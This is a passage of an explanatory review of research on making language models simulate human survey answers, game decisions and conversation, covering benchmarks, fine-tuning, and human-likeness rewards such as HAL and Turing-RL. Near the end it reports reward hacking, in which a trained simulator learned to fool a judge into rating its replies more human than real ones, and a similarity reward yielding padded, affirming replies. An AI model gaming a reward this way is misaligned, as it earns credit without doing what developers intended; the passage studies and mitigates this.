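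The main SimBench scores compare how well models forecast a group's responses when the researcher uses a method suited to each model. This is a fair comparison for somebody who wants to estimate a poll result, and a large post-trained model does best. Performance also seems to depend heavily on general knowledge. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, but at 0.71 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the answer they prefer.

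Psych-201 tests something closer to how well a model plays the participant, one response at a time. This is what matters for simulated patients or customers, though they also have to write. Psych-201 can't show how well a model would describe the participants as a group. To separate the effects of training and method completely, a researcher would also need stated percentages from base models, perhaps by having them complete the results table of a survey report. Hu and colleagues didn't try this.

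The gap between base and post-trained models is small on Psych-201, but many post-trained models did badly on SimBench when Hu and colleagues read their token probabilities. This may be because a Psych-201 transcript can contain a hundred of a person's earlier responses, from which even an initially overconfident model can pick up how much that person's responses vary. A SimBench question doesn't include any earlier responses.

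Base models are also harder to use. *OdysSim* (2026) scored the base and instruction-tuned versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on 14 tests of conversation, role-play and social reasoning. The instruction-tuned version scored higher on 13 and tied on the other. On MirrorBench, a conversation test, it scored 54.0 and the base model scored 13.9. Some of the tests measure skill, such as working out what another person believes, so a high score doesn't always mean that a model is human-like. But a base model that doesn't follow instructions is of little use as a simulated customer, even if its replies look natural. Pagan and colleagues found that models without instruction tuning were generally the hardest to tell from people on social media.

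### Strategic games

Base models do not win every comparison that reads both kinds of model in the same way, so the method of asking cannot be the whole explanation. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of open models on how well their token probabilities predicted 10,050 decisions by people in games with several rounds. In one game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value each round. In another, a seller who profits from every sale recommends products to a buyer, who learns over 20 rounds how far to trust the recommendations.

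In these games, the base model predicted people better than the post-trained model did in 213 of 235 comparisons. It still did better when both models received the same plain text (5 wins to 1) and when both received the chat format that only the post-trained model had learned (5.3 to 1). The same was true when the models were told to predict what a human would do or to act selfishly.

The result reversed when there was no history. The post-trained model was better in 57 of 71 pairs in games that people played only once, and in 62 of 90 pairs in choices between two lotteries. In bargaining games, post-trained models led by 61 wins to 32 in the first round, but base models led by 82 to 4 from the second round on.

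Shapira and colleagues explain this as a "normative bias", meaning that post-training moves predictions towards what people ought to do. In the single-round games, they compared the predictions with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. Human choices correlated with the equilibrium at 0.62, so it was a useful guide to human behaviour in these games. Post-trained models' predictions correlated with it at 0.41 and base models' at 0.28. Over several rounds, people retaliate, return favours and bluff, and the equilibrium is a less useful guide.

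This account fits the results well and explains why post-trained models don't get worse at everything. Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation. Base models spend all their training continuing text, so they may be better at picking up a pattern from a player's earlier choices. Shapira and colleagues leave open which aspect of repeated play gives base models their advantage.

The wins are also based on correlations, which don't measure how closely the distributions match. Suppose 70% of people cooperate in one game and 30% in another, and a model predicts 99% and 1%. Its predictions correlate perfectly with the human figures, but each is off by 29 percentage points. Post-trained models could therefore win on single-round games and still have the overconfident token probabilities that scored so badly on SimBench.

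The main comparisons are easier to reconcile side by side:

| Test | What the researchers read | Closer to people |
|---|---|---|
| Psych-201 (Binz and colleagues) | Likelihood of each response, for both | Base, in almost every pair, by a small margin |
| SimBench, main scores (Hu and colleagues) | Token probabilities for base, stated percentages for post-trained | Post-trained in 7 of 13 pairs, mostly the larger models |
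| SimBench, check on the method (Hu and colleagues) | Token probabilities, for both | Base, often by a wide margin |
| Games with several rounds (Shapira and colleagues) | Token probabilities, for both | Base in 213 of 235 comparisons |
| Games with one round (Shapira and colleagues) | Token probabilities, for both | Post-trained in 57 of 71 pairs |

None of these studies isolates preference optimisation from the rest of post-training across many models. The comparison of OLMo-2 stages is a partial exception, but it covers only three models, and its only results are the stated percentages.

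### Models released in 2026

Hu and colleagues tested no model from 2026, so their top score of 40.8 probably understates what current models can do. Other tests suggest that the newest models are more accurate about groups, but that their answers still vary too little when they simulate individuals.

Bang and colleagues asked eleven GPT and Claude models to predict how twenty kinds of subgroup, such as women or younger voters, answered poll questions. Depending on the model, the predictions were as informative as answers from 6 to 27 respondents in the group, and Claude Fable 5.2 did best. Using the survey's overall result as the prediction for every group was worth 15 respondents. When the prompt included that overall result, Claude Fable 5.2's predictions were worth 163. Simple arithmetic could achieve most of this gain, since adding the gap the model had originally predicted between the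 group and everyone else to the real overall result was worth 116. The model was much better at predicting how groups differ than at predicting the overall level of opinion.

*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) had models play the participants in 15 social science studies. The answers from four general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, varied too little within each experimental condition and exaggerated the effects of the treatments. Where a treatment had no real effect on people, the four models correctly showed none in only 2 to 5 comparisons, while Chiron, a model built to predict behaviour, did so in 14.

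These studies can't show whether post-training caused the low variation. The companies don't release base versions of their leading models, so outsiders can't repeat the Psych-201 comparison on those models.

### When people ask for advice

The study of everyday dilemmas by Taubenfeld and colleagues at Google also included no base models. However, it measured free-text replies, which are what users read, by having another model sort each reply into one of two courses of action.

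The researchers turned statements from personality questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness into 2,262 dilemmas. For each dilemma, ten people from a pool of 550 chose the better action. Each model answered every dilemma 20 times and was told to commit to one action. Where people were split evenly, the average model still gave the same advice more than 91% of the time.

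With only ten annotators, a group whose true split is 70/30 will divide 5–5 about one time in ten. Some of the "even" splits therefore come from groups that are less evenly divided, but this couldn't account for agreement above 91%.

Different assistants usually give the same answer, even to questions that people disagree on. Taubenfeld and colleagues took one answer from each of ten models from different families. At every level of human disagreement, at least 83% of the models, on average, gave the same answer. If each model had chosen between the two answers by coin toss, the average would have been 62%.

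When at least 80% of the annotators preferred one action, even some leading models recommended the other in 15% to 20% of cases. In one dilemma, a flash sale for a trip to Iceland was ending in five minutes, and the user hadn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten annotators said to wait, but Grok 4 recommended booking. In another, nine in ten annotators thought a manager should hide their own fear of layoffs from a panicking team, but Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting it.

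### Reading times, brain recordings and cognitive biases

People tend to read a word more slowly when it is hard to predict from the words before it. Researchers can therefore test a language model by checking whether readers slow down at the words to which it assigns low probability. Reading times are useful evidence because people don't have to state an opinion or pick an option. Binz and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kuribayashi and colleagues in which base models predicted reading times better than instruction-tuned models did. Binz and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which larger language models fitted reading times less well than smaller ones, so a base model doesn't automatically become more human-like as it gets better at predicting text.

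There is much less evidence from brain recordings. The most relevant study that Binz and colleagues cite found that image-recognition networks became worse models of part of the visual cortex as their performance improved. This is a reason not to assume that better systems resemble brains more, but the study involved neither language nor post-training.

The evidence from cognitive biases is mixed. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5. Binz and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which earlier language models made intuitive mistakes like this one but ChatGPT didn't. Shapira and colleagues, however, cite work by Itzhak and colleagues in which instruction tuning introduced biases that base models lacked. Other studies cited in the two papers found that models trained with RLHF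 don't reproduce people's biases in answering surveys, and that some models show stronger biases than people do in moral decisions.

These findings are compatible because a more biased model is not necessarily more human-like. If 60% of people get the bat-and-ball problem wrong, a model that always gets it wrong is as far from the human rate as one that gets it wrong 20% of the time. Checking whether a model shows a bias is therefore a poor test of human-likeness unless the researcher also compares the bias's strength in the model and in people.

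### Is the drift a fault?

Post-training is partly meant to make an assistant behave less like people. People make mistakes in arithmetic, fall for the bat-and-ball puzzle and press the wrong key for "seaplane", and few users would want software that made these mistakes as often. Reasoning was one of the two areas of Psych-201 where post-training reduced human-likeness the most. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's mental shortcuts and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. A developer could reasonably count that as a success. Taubenfeld and colleagues call their comparison a diagnostic, and don't argue that an assistant should choose its advice at random in proportion to public opinion.

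The reply is that a simulation needs to reproduce people's mistakes. If an online marketplace tests a new bargaining system on simulated traders who are always fair and never hold a grudge, it could miss the behaviour that makes the system fail with real people. Shapira and colleagues add that the problem can be hard to notice, because a model of ideal behaviour and a model of actual behaviour make the same predictions where people behave as they should. A successful replication in those cases doesn't show which model the researcher has.

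These positions are compatible because the assistant and the simulator can be different models. A company can offer a post-trained assistant and run its simulations on a base model or a model trained specifically on human responses. Training a model on human responses seems feasible, since Centaur predicted people's behavior on new tasks better after additional training on data from psychology experiments.

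The argument from human error also justifies only part of the drift. Language was the other area where post-training most reduced the match with human responses, and it includes tasks such as saying the first word that comes to mind, which involve no mistake to correct. The argument also doesn't justify telling a user to book a holiday that ten out of ten people would hold off on booking, or recommending the same option to millions of users with the same dilemma.

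## Training on human responses to match their distribution

A developer who wants a model to answer as people do can train it on the answers people gave rather than on preference data, which record the answers people like. The usual method is supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability the model gives each human answer.

### Why likelihood training moves a model towards people

Suppose a model answers tea 90% of the time, coffee 8% and water 2%, while the human shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. Training takes one person's answer x at a time and adjusts the model to reduce −ln q(x), where q(x) is the probability the model gave that answer. This changes the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. An answer of "tea" pushes the tea logit up by only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, because the model already gave tea a high probability. An answer of "water" pushes the water logit up by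 0.98 and the tea logit down by 0.9.

Averaged over many people, the push on answer i is

pᵢ − qᵢ

where p is the human share. Here that is −0.30 for tea, +0.22 for coffee and +0.08 for water. The pushes cancel out only when the model's distribution equals the human one. Nobody has to calculate the human shares first, because the mix of answers in the data already contains them.

This argument assumes that the training data contains many answers to each question. If each question has only one answer, the model can reach the lowest training loss by giving that answer a probability of 100%. It learns a realistic spread only if it generalises from similar questions, and a model that trains too long on too little data memorises the answers instead.

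The model also learns the distribution of whoever supplied the data. If tea drinkers were twice as likely as others to answer the drinks question, the sample would be 75% tea, 19% coffee and 6% water, and perfect training would reproduce those figures.

Finally, sampling settings can distort the distribution a model has learned. At a temperature of 0.5, a model that has learned 60/30/10 exactly will answer 78/20/2. Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. At 90%, it would remove water.

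### Fine-tuning on survey results

Thousands of people answer each survey question, so surveys avoid the problem of having only one answer per question. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four open models on 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. Each prompt named a group, such as people living in the southern United States, and the target was that group's whole response distribution. The loss was KL(P‖Q), which has the same optimum as the average negative log-likelihood. Some earlier work used only the most popular option as the target, which would train a model to always choose that option.

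Suh and colleagues tested the models on Pew questions from other waves of the panel and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the answers of 22 groups.

| Prediction | Pew questions | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 2 7B, best prompt | 0.173 | 0.206 |
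| Llama 3 70B, best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Llama 3 70B, fine-tuned | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| A resample of the human respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

When only prompted, the small model was hardly better than giving every answer an equal share. After fine-tuning, it beat a prompted model ten times its size. The gains carried over to new topics and to another organisation's questions, although both surveys are American. Even the best model was about three times as far from the human responses as a resample of the respondents was. Suh and colleagues recommend using such models to pilot surveys and decide which groups to oversample, but don't propose replacing the respondents.

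Some of the improvement from this kind of training may come from making overconfident answers less extreme. In an experiment by Jo, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct initially had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.22 from human responses on 1,506 Pew questions. Fine-tuning reduced the distance to 0.13 on questions the model had not seen. Choosing a single temperature for all questions instead reduced it to 0.17, so more than half the gain required no knowledge of which opinions are popular. Choosing the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but that requires knowing the human answers in advance.

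Jo also trained the model on *Family Feud* questions, which people can answer however they like. An answer like "umbrella" may consist of two tokens, "um" and "brella", so Jo arranged the human answers as a tree of tokens. At each branch, the target for each token was the share of people whose answer continued with that token. To score the model, Jo generated 100 answers per question and grouped those with similar meanings.

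The average total variation distance fell from 0.74 to 0.67 on new questions and to 0.60 on the training questions, a gap that suggests some overfitting. Before training, the model had no answer in common with people on about 30% of questions, and training cut this to 20% on new ones. Jo used only a tenth of the questions for training, and the model was very small, so better results are probably possible. The training also had side effects that Jo calls unpredictable, including a loss of creative ability.

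### Centaur

Centaur applies the same idea to behaviour in experiments. It is Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on the responses of about 60,000 participants in Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. Binz and colleagues tested it on Psych-201 tasks that were not in its training data and found that fine-tuning improved its predictions of people's responses by an average Cohen's d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10). That is at least twice the average loss from ordinary post-training. Post-training therefore doesn't have to make a model less human-like, and the effect depends on what the training rewards.

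Centaur did less well on SimBench, where a uniform guess scores 0 and a perfect match scores 100. Hu and colleagues reported a score of 8.54 for Centaur, compared with 1.2 for the base model and 16.56 for the general instruction-tuned version. So training on human responses helped with unfamiliar tasks, but ordinary instruction tuning helped about twice as much.

The instruction-tuned model did best on questions where most people agree, while Centaur kept the base model's ability to represent divided opinion. SimBench's questions are about named populations, and learning how volunteers behave in gambling tasks may not teach a model to use a description of, say, Latin American voters. Instruction tuning could help with that, even though its data doesn't show how people vary.

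The method of asking also favours the instruction-tuned model, which was scored on the percentages it stated. The result is therefore good evidence that this model is better at forecasting a group's answers, but not that it would be better at simulating participants one at a time. Hu and colleagues expect the best simulators to combine both kinds of training. Neither kind is close to sufficient yet, since Centaur's score is less than a tenth of the way from a uniform guess to a perfect match.

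### Learning the user's side of a conversation

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained models to write the user's messages in a chat instead of the assistant's. They used 343,951 English conversations from WildChat and added a special token to mark where the user leaves. To give the simulator a goal, they had GPT-4o write a short summary of what each user was trying to do. The summaries left out details because models given a full description simply repeated it.

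Perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, measures how closely a model's predictions match human responses. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between seven equally likely tokens. On PRISM, a collection of conversations separate from its training data, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 7.4, compared with 40.9 for the base model it started from and 36.3 for the instruction-tuned version of that base model.

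Base models were also better starting points than instruction-tuned ones. When Naous and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, the 8-billion-parameter simulator had a worse perplexity than the 1-billion-parameter one (27.3 against 18.5). Some effects of assistant training seem to have persisted after further training on user messages.

UserLM-8b was much better than prompted assistants at predicting when a conversation would end, a task that Ivey and colleagues had found prompted simulators did poorly. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed endings and false ones, was 64 out of 100, compared with 1 to 15 for the prompted assistants. UserLM-8b's opening messages were also as varied in vocabulary as those of real users.

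Naous and colleagues then had GPT-4o help simulated users with maths and coding problems. It succeeded 74.6% of the time when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% of the time when UserLM-8b did. They see the lower figure as a more realistic estimate, which is plausible, but a simulator can also lower an assistant's score by imitating users poorly. UserLM-8b passed on about 76% of the information in the problem, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, and often added requirements of its own. Real users also leave out information and add requirements, but none attempted these problems, so we don't know which figure is closer to GPT-4o's success rate with real users.

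### Rewarding similarity to the real reply

Likelihood training rewards a model for predicting the exact words a user wrote. If the user wrote "bad idea", the model gets no direct credit for "not a good start", although the opinion is the same. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *HumanLM* that such training teaches a model more about a user's style, such as a fondness for emojis, and less about what the user thinks.

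One method trains Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning. The model receives a profile of the user and something to respond to, such as a news report. It sometimes writes a full response and sometimes only describes the user's state of mind on one of six dimensions: belief, goal, emotion, value, stance or style of communication. A judge model compares each attempt with the user's real response, and the score becomes the reward. Scoring the dimensions separately lets the reward reflect which one the model got wrong. With a single overall score, a response with the right emotion and the wrong stance could earn the same reward as the reverse.

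Wu and colleagues tested this on six datasets, including book reviews, political comments and work emails. A different judge model scored how well each response matched the key points of the real one, out of 100. The averages were:

- 6.5 after supervised fine-tuning on the real responses
- 9.5 for the original model
- 10.4 when the reward covered only the full response
- 13.2 for HumanLM

In another test, 111 people responded to a Reddit post and compared their own response with three simulated ones. They rated HumanLM's response the most similar 41% of the time, the original model's 31%, and the response from the model trained with the simpler reward 28%.

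A similarity score is biased against a model that has learned the right spread, so the low score for supervised fine-tuning is weaker evidence against it than it looks. Rewarding a model for naming the same drink as the recorded person has the same flaw as counting correct guesses, so training on that reward would produce a model that always answers tea. Part of fine-tuning's low score probably reflects a real fault, since Wu and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model's responses were too long and often took the opposite side from the user. Their tests don't show whether HumanLM's responses are as varied as people's, and Wu and colleagues leave diversity to future work.

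### Rewarding the probability of the real reply

A reward can avoid this bias by using the probability that the model gives to the real reply. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, compared the two kinds of reward on everyday conversations, using the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They also wanted the model to reason before it replied. This makes the probability hard to calculate, because the real reply y could follow from any of countless chains of reasoning z. Its probability in context x is an average over all of them, so they maximise a lower bound:

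ln p(y | x) = ln E[p(y | x, z)] ≥ E[ln p(y | x, z)]

Here E is the average over the chains of reasoning that the model might write. For example, if two chains are equally likely, and the real reply has probability 0.8 after one and 0.2 after the other, the left side is ln 0.5 = −0.69 and the right side is −0.92. Training both makes the real reply more likely after each chain and makes the model more likely to write chains that predict the reply well.

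The table shows the average log-probability of real replies in new conversations, where higher is better. Two annotators also chose between the model's reply and the real one in 100 conversations.

| Training | Log-probability of real replies | Win rate against people |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −1.72 | 47.3% |
| Probability reward, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.8% |
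| Similarity reward, no reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
| Similarity reward, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |

The similarity reward rose throughout training while the model became steadily worse at predicting human responses. Its replies grew long and full of unnecessary affirmations, and they never won a comparison. The two successful methods differ more clearly in log-probabilities than in win rates, where the 2.5-point gap could easily be due to chance with so few conversations.

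This seems to contradict the HumanLM results, in which a similarity reward helped. One likely reason is that the two studies judged similarity differently. Gandhi and colleagues used the same 3-billion-parameter model as the judge and rewarded replies for including everything in the real reply, so a model could raise its score by saying more. Wu and colleagues used a stronger judge and a score meant to penalize extra points.

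*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a judge-based reward and also tests the similarity and probability rewards, using Qwen3-8B models that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. On Reddit discussions, adding a similarity reward raised the share of trials in which people mistook the model's reply for the user's from 41% to 52%. In conversations with chatbots it made no difference (49% and 50%). The probability reward did worse than the similarity reward according to a judge model. But the experiment left out the part of that method's training that makes the real reply more likely after each chain of reasoning, so this was not a full test of the method.

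All these simulators learn from one recorded reply in each context, although, as Wang and colleagues point out, the same person could have said many different things. With likelihood training, that reply is a noisy sample, and the noise averages out over enough similar contexts. More data doesn't solve the problem when the model is rewarded for similarity to the recorded reply, because the most typical reply remains the best one to give.

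### PolyAlign: a different target for each situation

People answer trivia questions more briefly than requests for advice, so in *PolyAlign*, Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) try to match human responses separately in each kind of situation. They collected English and Chinese datasets of questions, instructions and conversations, and trained four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters.

The human responses were first sorted into buckets by language, task type, response length, and whether the exchange had one turn or several. The bucket for short English answers to single questions had 207,022 training examples, while the one for very long English replies to instructions had only 646.

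The second step is supervised fine-tuning with equal total weight for every bucket. If there are N examples in B buckets, each example in a bucket of size n has the weight

w = N / (B × n)

With two buckets of 900 and 100 examples, the weights per example are 0.56 and 5, so each bucket has a total weight of 500. This stops common situations from dominating training.

But length is a property of the answer, so the weights can also distort the distribution the model learns. Suppose 90% of people answer a question briefly and 10% at length, and their answers fall into these two buckets. After weighting, each group makes up half of the training signal, so the model learns to give long answers five times as often as people do.

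The third step defines a distance from human writing. For each bucket and each linguistic feature, Sai Teja and colleagues find the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the human responses. A response inside the range scores 0 on that feature. A response outside it scores its distance to the nearest edge, usually divided by the width of the range. For example, if the range for average sentence length is 5 to 25 words, a response that averages 35 scores (35 − 25)/20 = 0.5. The distance from human writing is the average score over all the features. A separate model, the critic, learns to predict this distance from the text.

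The last step adds the critic to DPO. The preferred answer in each pair is the human response, and the rejected one is a model's answer to the same prompt, so no rater's taste is involved. The new loss is

DPO loss + λ × [p × s(human) + (1 − p) × s(model)]

where s is the critic's distance for each response, p is close to 1 when the trained model strongly favours the human one, and λ sets the strength of the new term. When the critic places the human response closer to the human range, the new term pushes in the same direction as DPO. When the critic gets the order wrong, the two terms conflict.

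Sai Teja and colleagues combine several measures of usefulness and naturalness into one score. On this score, one of their two methods came first in seven of the eight combinations of model and language. Equal weighting beat ordinary fine-tuning in seven, and DPO with the critic beat standard DPO in all eight. The results on MAUVE are less favourable. MAUVE compares whole sets of texts, so it bears most directly on how closely the outputs match human responses.

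| Model | English: ordinary fine-tuning | English: equal weights | English: DPO with critic | Chinese: ordinary fine-tuning | Chinese: equal weights | Chinese: DPO with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.947 | 0.939 | 0.846 | 0.918 | 0.968 | 0.851 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.911 | 0.871 | 0.788 | 0.946 | 0.967 | 0.852 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.918 | 0.903 | 0.779 | 0.949 | 0.964 | 0.748 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.750 | 0.879 | 0.948 | 0.707 |

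Equal weighting improved the match in Chinese and slightly worsened it in English. The version with the critic was the worst of the three in every row for both languages.

A second measure compares the model and human distributions of each linguistic feature within each bucket, in units of the human standard deviation. Equal weighting did well in English, with gaps of 0.25 to 0.43, compared with 1.1 to 649 for ordinary fine-tuning. The very large values arise partly because the measure divides by the human standard deviation, which is close to zero when human responses barely vary on a feature.

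In Chinese, three results were very poor. Gemma 2 2B had a gap of 39.4 after equal weighting, but almost all of it came from one bucket of 37 test examples, and without that bucket the gap was 0.47. With the critic, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-3B both had gaps of 23.5. Removing the worst bucket made almost no difference, because both models had moved away from human writing in many situations. Qwen2.5-3B's gap had been only 0.58 after equal weighting, so the increase came in the final step, with the critic. Sai Teja and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated critic can steer a model towards a distorted version of the human distribution.

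Human raters nevertheless gave the version with the critic the highest average marks in both languages. It averaged 4.81 out of 5 in English and 4.79 in Chinese, compared with 4.72 and 4.73 for equal weighting. The raters judged single responses for usefulness and naturalness, so they could not notice a lack of variety.

The distance would be too weak a target even with a perfect critic. If the human range for sentence length is 5 to 25 words, a model whose sentences always have 15 words gets a distance of zero. A model that matched the human distribution exactly would get a larger distance, because each range excludes a fifth of human responses by definition. With ten independent features, only about 11% of human responses (0.8¹⁰) would be inside all ten ranges. Minimising the distance therefore rewards a model for being less varied than people, which may help to explain the lower MAUVE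 scores.

The tests are also a poor measure of how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary, because Sai Teja and colleagues generated the responses at a temperature of 0.1. At that setting, a model that had learned the drinks distribution perfectly would answer "tea" 99.9% of the time.

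## Training with a human-likeness score or judge as the reward

A developer can use a Turing test to train a model by rewarding it whenever the judge mistakes its reply for a person's. The developer then doesn't have to define what makes writing human. But training needs many thousands of verdicts, so a program has to replace the human judge, and the model learns to write replies that the program classifies as human.

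### A score built from Turing test transcripts

*HAL* (Hasan, Zhao and Hoque, 2026) uses transcripts from Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, limited to the 557 games in which both conversations had at least 50 words. The judges had correctly identified the human player in 55% of these games.

Hasan and colleagues gave GPT-5 both conversations from each game and asked which player was human and what revealed it. GPT-5 was right 65% of the time and produced 2,735 statements about human conversation. The researchers clustered these statements and used a language model to summarize them as 32 traits, such as texting in lower case or admitting ignorance.

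GPT-5 then rated each conversation by itself on every trait, from 1 (mostly absent) to 5 (clearly present). A logistic regression learned a weight w for each trait from the games, and the score is the weighted sum of the ratings A:

score = Σ wᵢAᵢ − 2.66

The estimated probability that the speaker is human is 1 / (1 + exp(−score)). This estimate classified 77.5% of conversations correctly with all 32 traits and 77.1% with only the 16 that had the largest weights, so Hasan and colleagues kept those 16.

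The formula's 77% and the judges' 55% come from different tasks. The judges compared two players and knew that exactly one was human, which should have helped them. But the regression was fitted to labelled games, which the judges never saw. This may also explain why GPT-5 did better with the formula than by itself, since it could detect the traits but needed labelled games to weight them. The 77% may be slightly too high, because the traits came from all the games, including those later used to test the formula.

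The score also worked on medical conversations from another study, in which either an actor or GPT-3.5 played a cancer patient. In 91% of randomly chosen pairs, it ranked the actor's conversation above GPT-3.5's, though GPT-3.5 is a very old model and probably easy to tell from a human.

### Why idiomatic phrasing counts against a speaker

GPT-5 had proposed all 16 traits as signs of a human, yet nine of them have negative weights. The table shows some examples.

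| Trait | Weight |
|---|---|
| Brief, casual replies | +1.37 |
| Small typos and informal grammar | +0.71 |
| Lower-case texting | +0.47 |
| Casual slang and abbreviations | −0.22 |
| Natural follow-up questions | −0.43 |
| Niche cultural references | −0.50 |
| Natural, idiomatic phrasing | −0.73 |

Hasan and colleagues explain that the regression sets each weight by how well the trait separates people from machines in this data, and that a weight can be negative. This can happen when traits overlap. For example, brief, casual messages often contain slang, so once the formula accounts for brevity, the weight on slang reflects only the difference between people and machines whose messages are equally brief.

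The models' instructions probably mattered too. Jones and Bergen's persona prompt called for slang and knowledge of internet culture. If the models overdid it, slang and niche references would have become signs of a machine. The weights may therefore reflect how GPT-4.5 and Llama behaved with that prompt as much as how people talk.

A weighted sum is also a risky reward because it never penalises taking a trait too far. The highest possible score, about 12.1, would go to a speaker with the top ratings for brevity, typos and impatience and the lowest for humour, follow-up questions and idiomatic phrasing. The actors in the medical study averaged −1.7, so a model that kept raising its score would eventually pass the human average and become less like people again.

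### Training on the score

Hasan and colleagues invented 1,800 patients and had eight models write several complete consultations for each. They scored the consultations, then paired two for the same patient when their scores differed by at least half a standard deviation. This gave 7,175 pairs for DPO, with the higher-scoring consultation in each pair marked as preferred.

Models wrote both sides of every pair, so human writing influenced this stage only through the 16 weights. The training may have partly taught models to imitate whichever model scored best. Consultations by Llama 3.1 405B averaged −2.7, while those by GPT-4.1 averaged −5.4.

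Hasan and colleagues trained seven open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The score rose for all of them, with no clear relation to size. In Qwen2.5-14B, brevity, the trait with the largest weight, changed most. The model's ratings also became less varied on brevity, follow-up questions, staying on topic and giving direct personal answers, but more varied on slang and references to recent activity.

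A weighted sum should produce some loss of variation, since the reward for brevity is highest when every conversation gets a 5. Hasan and colleagues call these observations inconclusive. They did not compare the ratings with those of human patients, so the narrower spread could be closer to the human spread or further from it.

They then asked 69 people to play doctors. In each of 326 comparisons, a participant talked to two chatbots playing the same patient and rated which was more human-like on a five-point scale. A "certain" choice counted as a full win, a "likely" one as three quarters of a win, and a tie as half a win.

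| Model | Comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B after HAL training | 227 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-14B before HAL training | 207 | 54% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 218 | 34% |

The trained model's lead over GPT-4o-mini is clear, but its 8-point lead over the version it started from could be due to chance. The totals imply that only 108 comparisons were between those two versions, and Hasan and colleagues don't report those results separately.

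Both players were chatbots, so these win rates also aren't equivalent to those in a Turing test, where a model competes against a person. A model could beat every other chatbot and still lose every game against a person. The experiment suggests that HAL makes a model seem more human, but it didn't measure how close the model comes to real patients.

### Turing-RL

Wang and colleagues' method, Turing-RL, instead compares each reply with a real one. The model reads some of a user's earlier messages and a current conversation, then writes the user's next message. A much larger judge model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, receives this message and the user's real one in random order and predicts which one the user wrote.

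The judge rates both replies on whether they respond to the right point, have a goal that this user might have, and match the user's style and length. It subtracts penalties for faults such as assistant-like phrasing. The gap between the totals becomes a score s from 1 (the real reply is definitely the user's) to 7 (the model's reply is), with 4 meaning that the judge can't tell. The reward is

r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

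A score of 4 earns 0.5, and any score of 5 or more earns 0.67.

For each prompt, the model writes four replies, and the training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Wang and colleagues also penalise replies that are much longer or shorter than the real one.

Wang and colleagues tested the result on conversations with chatbots and on Reddit discussions. For each dataset and model, people made 600 choices between a real reply and a simulated one. The baselines were the fine-tuned model that training started from and a version trained with a similarity reward. The log-probability version was not included in this test. The table shows how often people picked the model's reply, with 95% intervals.

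| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 49% ± 6 | 41% ± 5 |
| With similarity reward | 50% ± 6 | 52% ± 5 |
| With Turing reward | 57% ± 5 | 50% ± 5 |

On chat, the Turing reward's lead over both alternatives was statistically significant, and Wang and colleagues treat its result as the most human-like. It is the best result for a model that has to pass as human, but 57% is a worse match with people than 50%, for the same reason that GPT-4.5's 73% was.

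On Reddit, the Turing and similarity rewards did about equally well. The judges there could detect at least some poor imitations, since they identified the real reply 59% of the time against the fine-tuned model's. On chat, even the weakest model scored 49%, so the test doesn't show that those judges could detect a bad simulator.

### Seeming more human than people

The reward stops rising at a score of 5 because Wang and colleagues had seen reward hacking (earning reward without doing what the developer wanted) in early experiments. Their model had learned to write replies that the judge considered clearly more human than the real ones. Without a cap, training would keep encouraging this.

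The cap limits the incentive to outdo people but doesn't remove it. A model that matched its user exactly would win some comparisons and lose others. If it scored 6 half the time and 2 half the time, its average reward would be 0.42. A model that always scored 5 would earn 0.67, even though a judge who favors the model every time has detected a difference between it and the user.

The drinks example, with its 60/30/10 split, shows the effect on variety. Suppose the judge scores the model's drink 6 if it is more popular than the person's, 4 if it is the same drink and 2 if it is less popular. The table shows the average reward.

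| Cap | Always tea | Exact match with people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 5, as in Turing-RL | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

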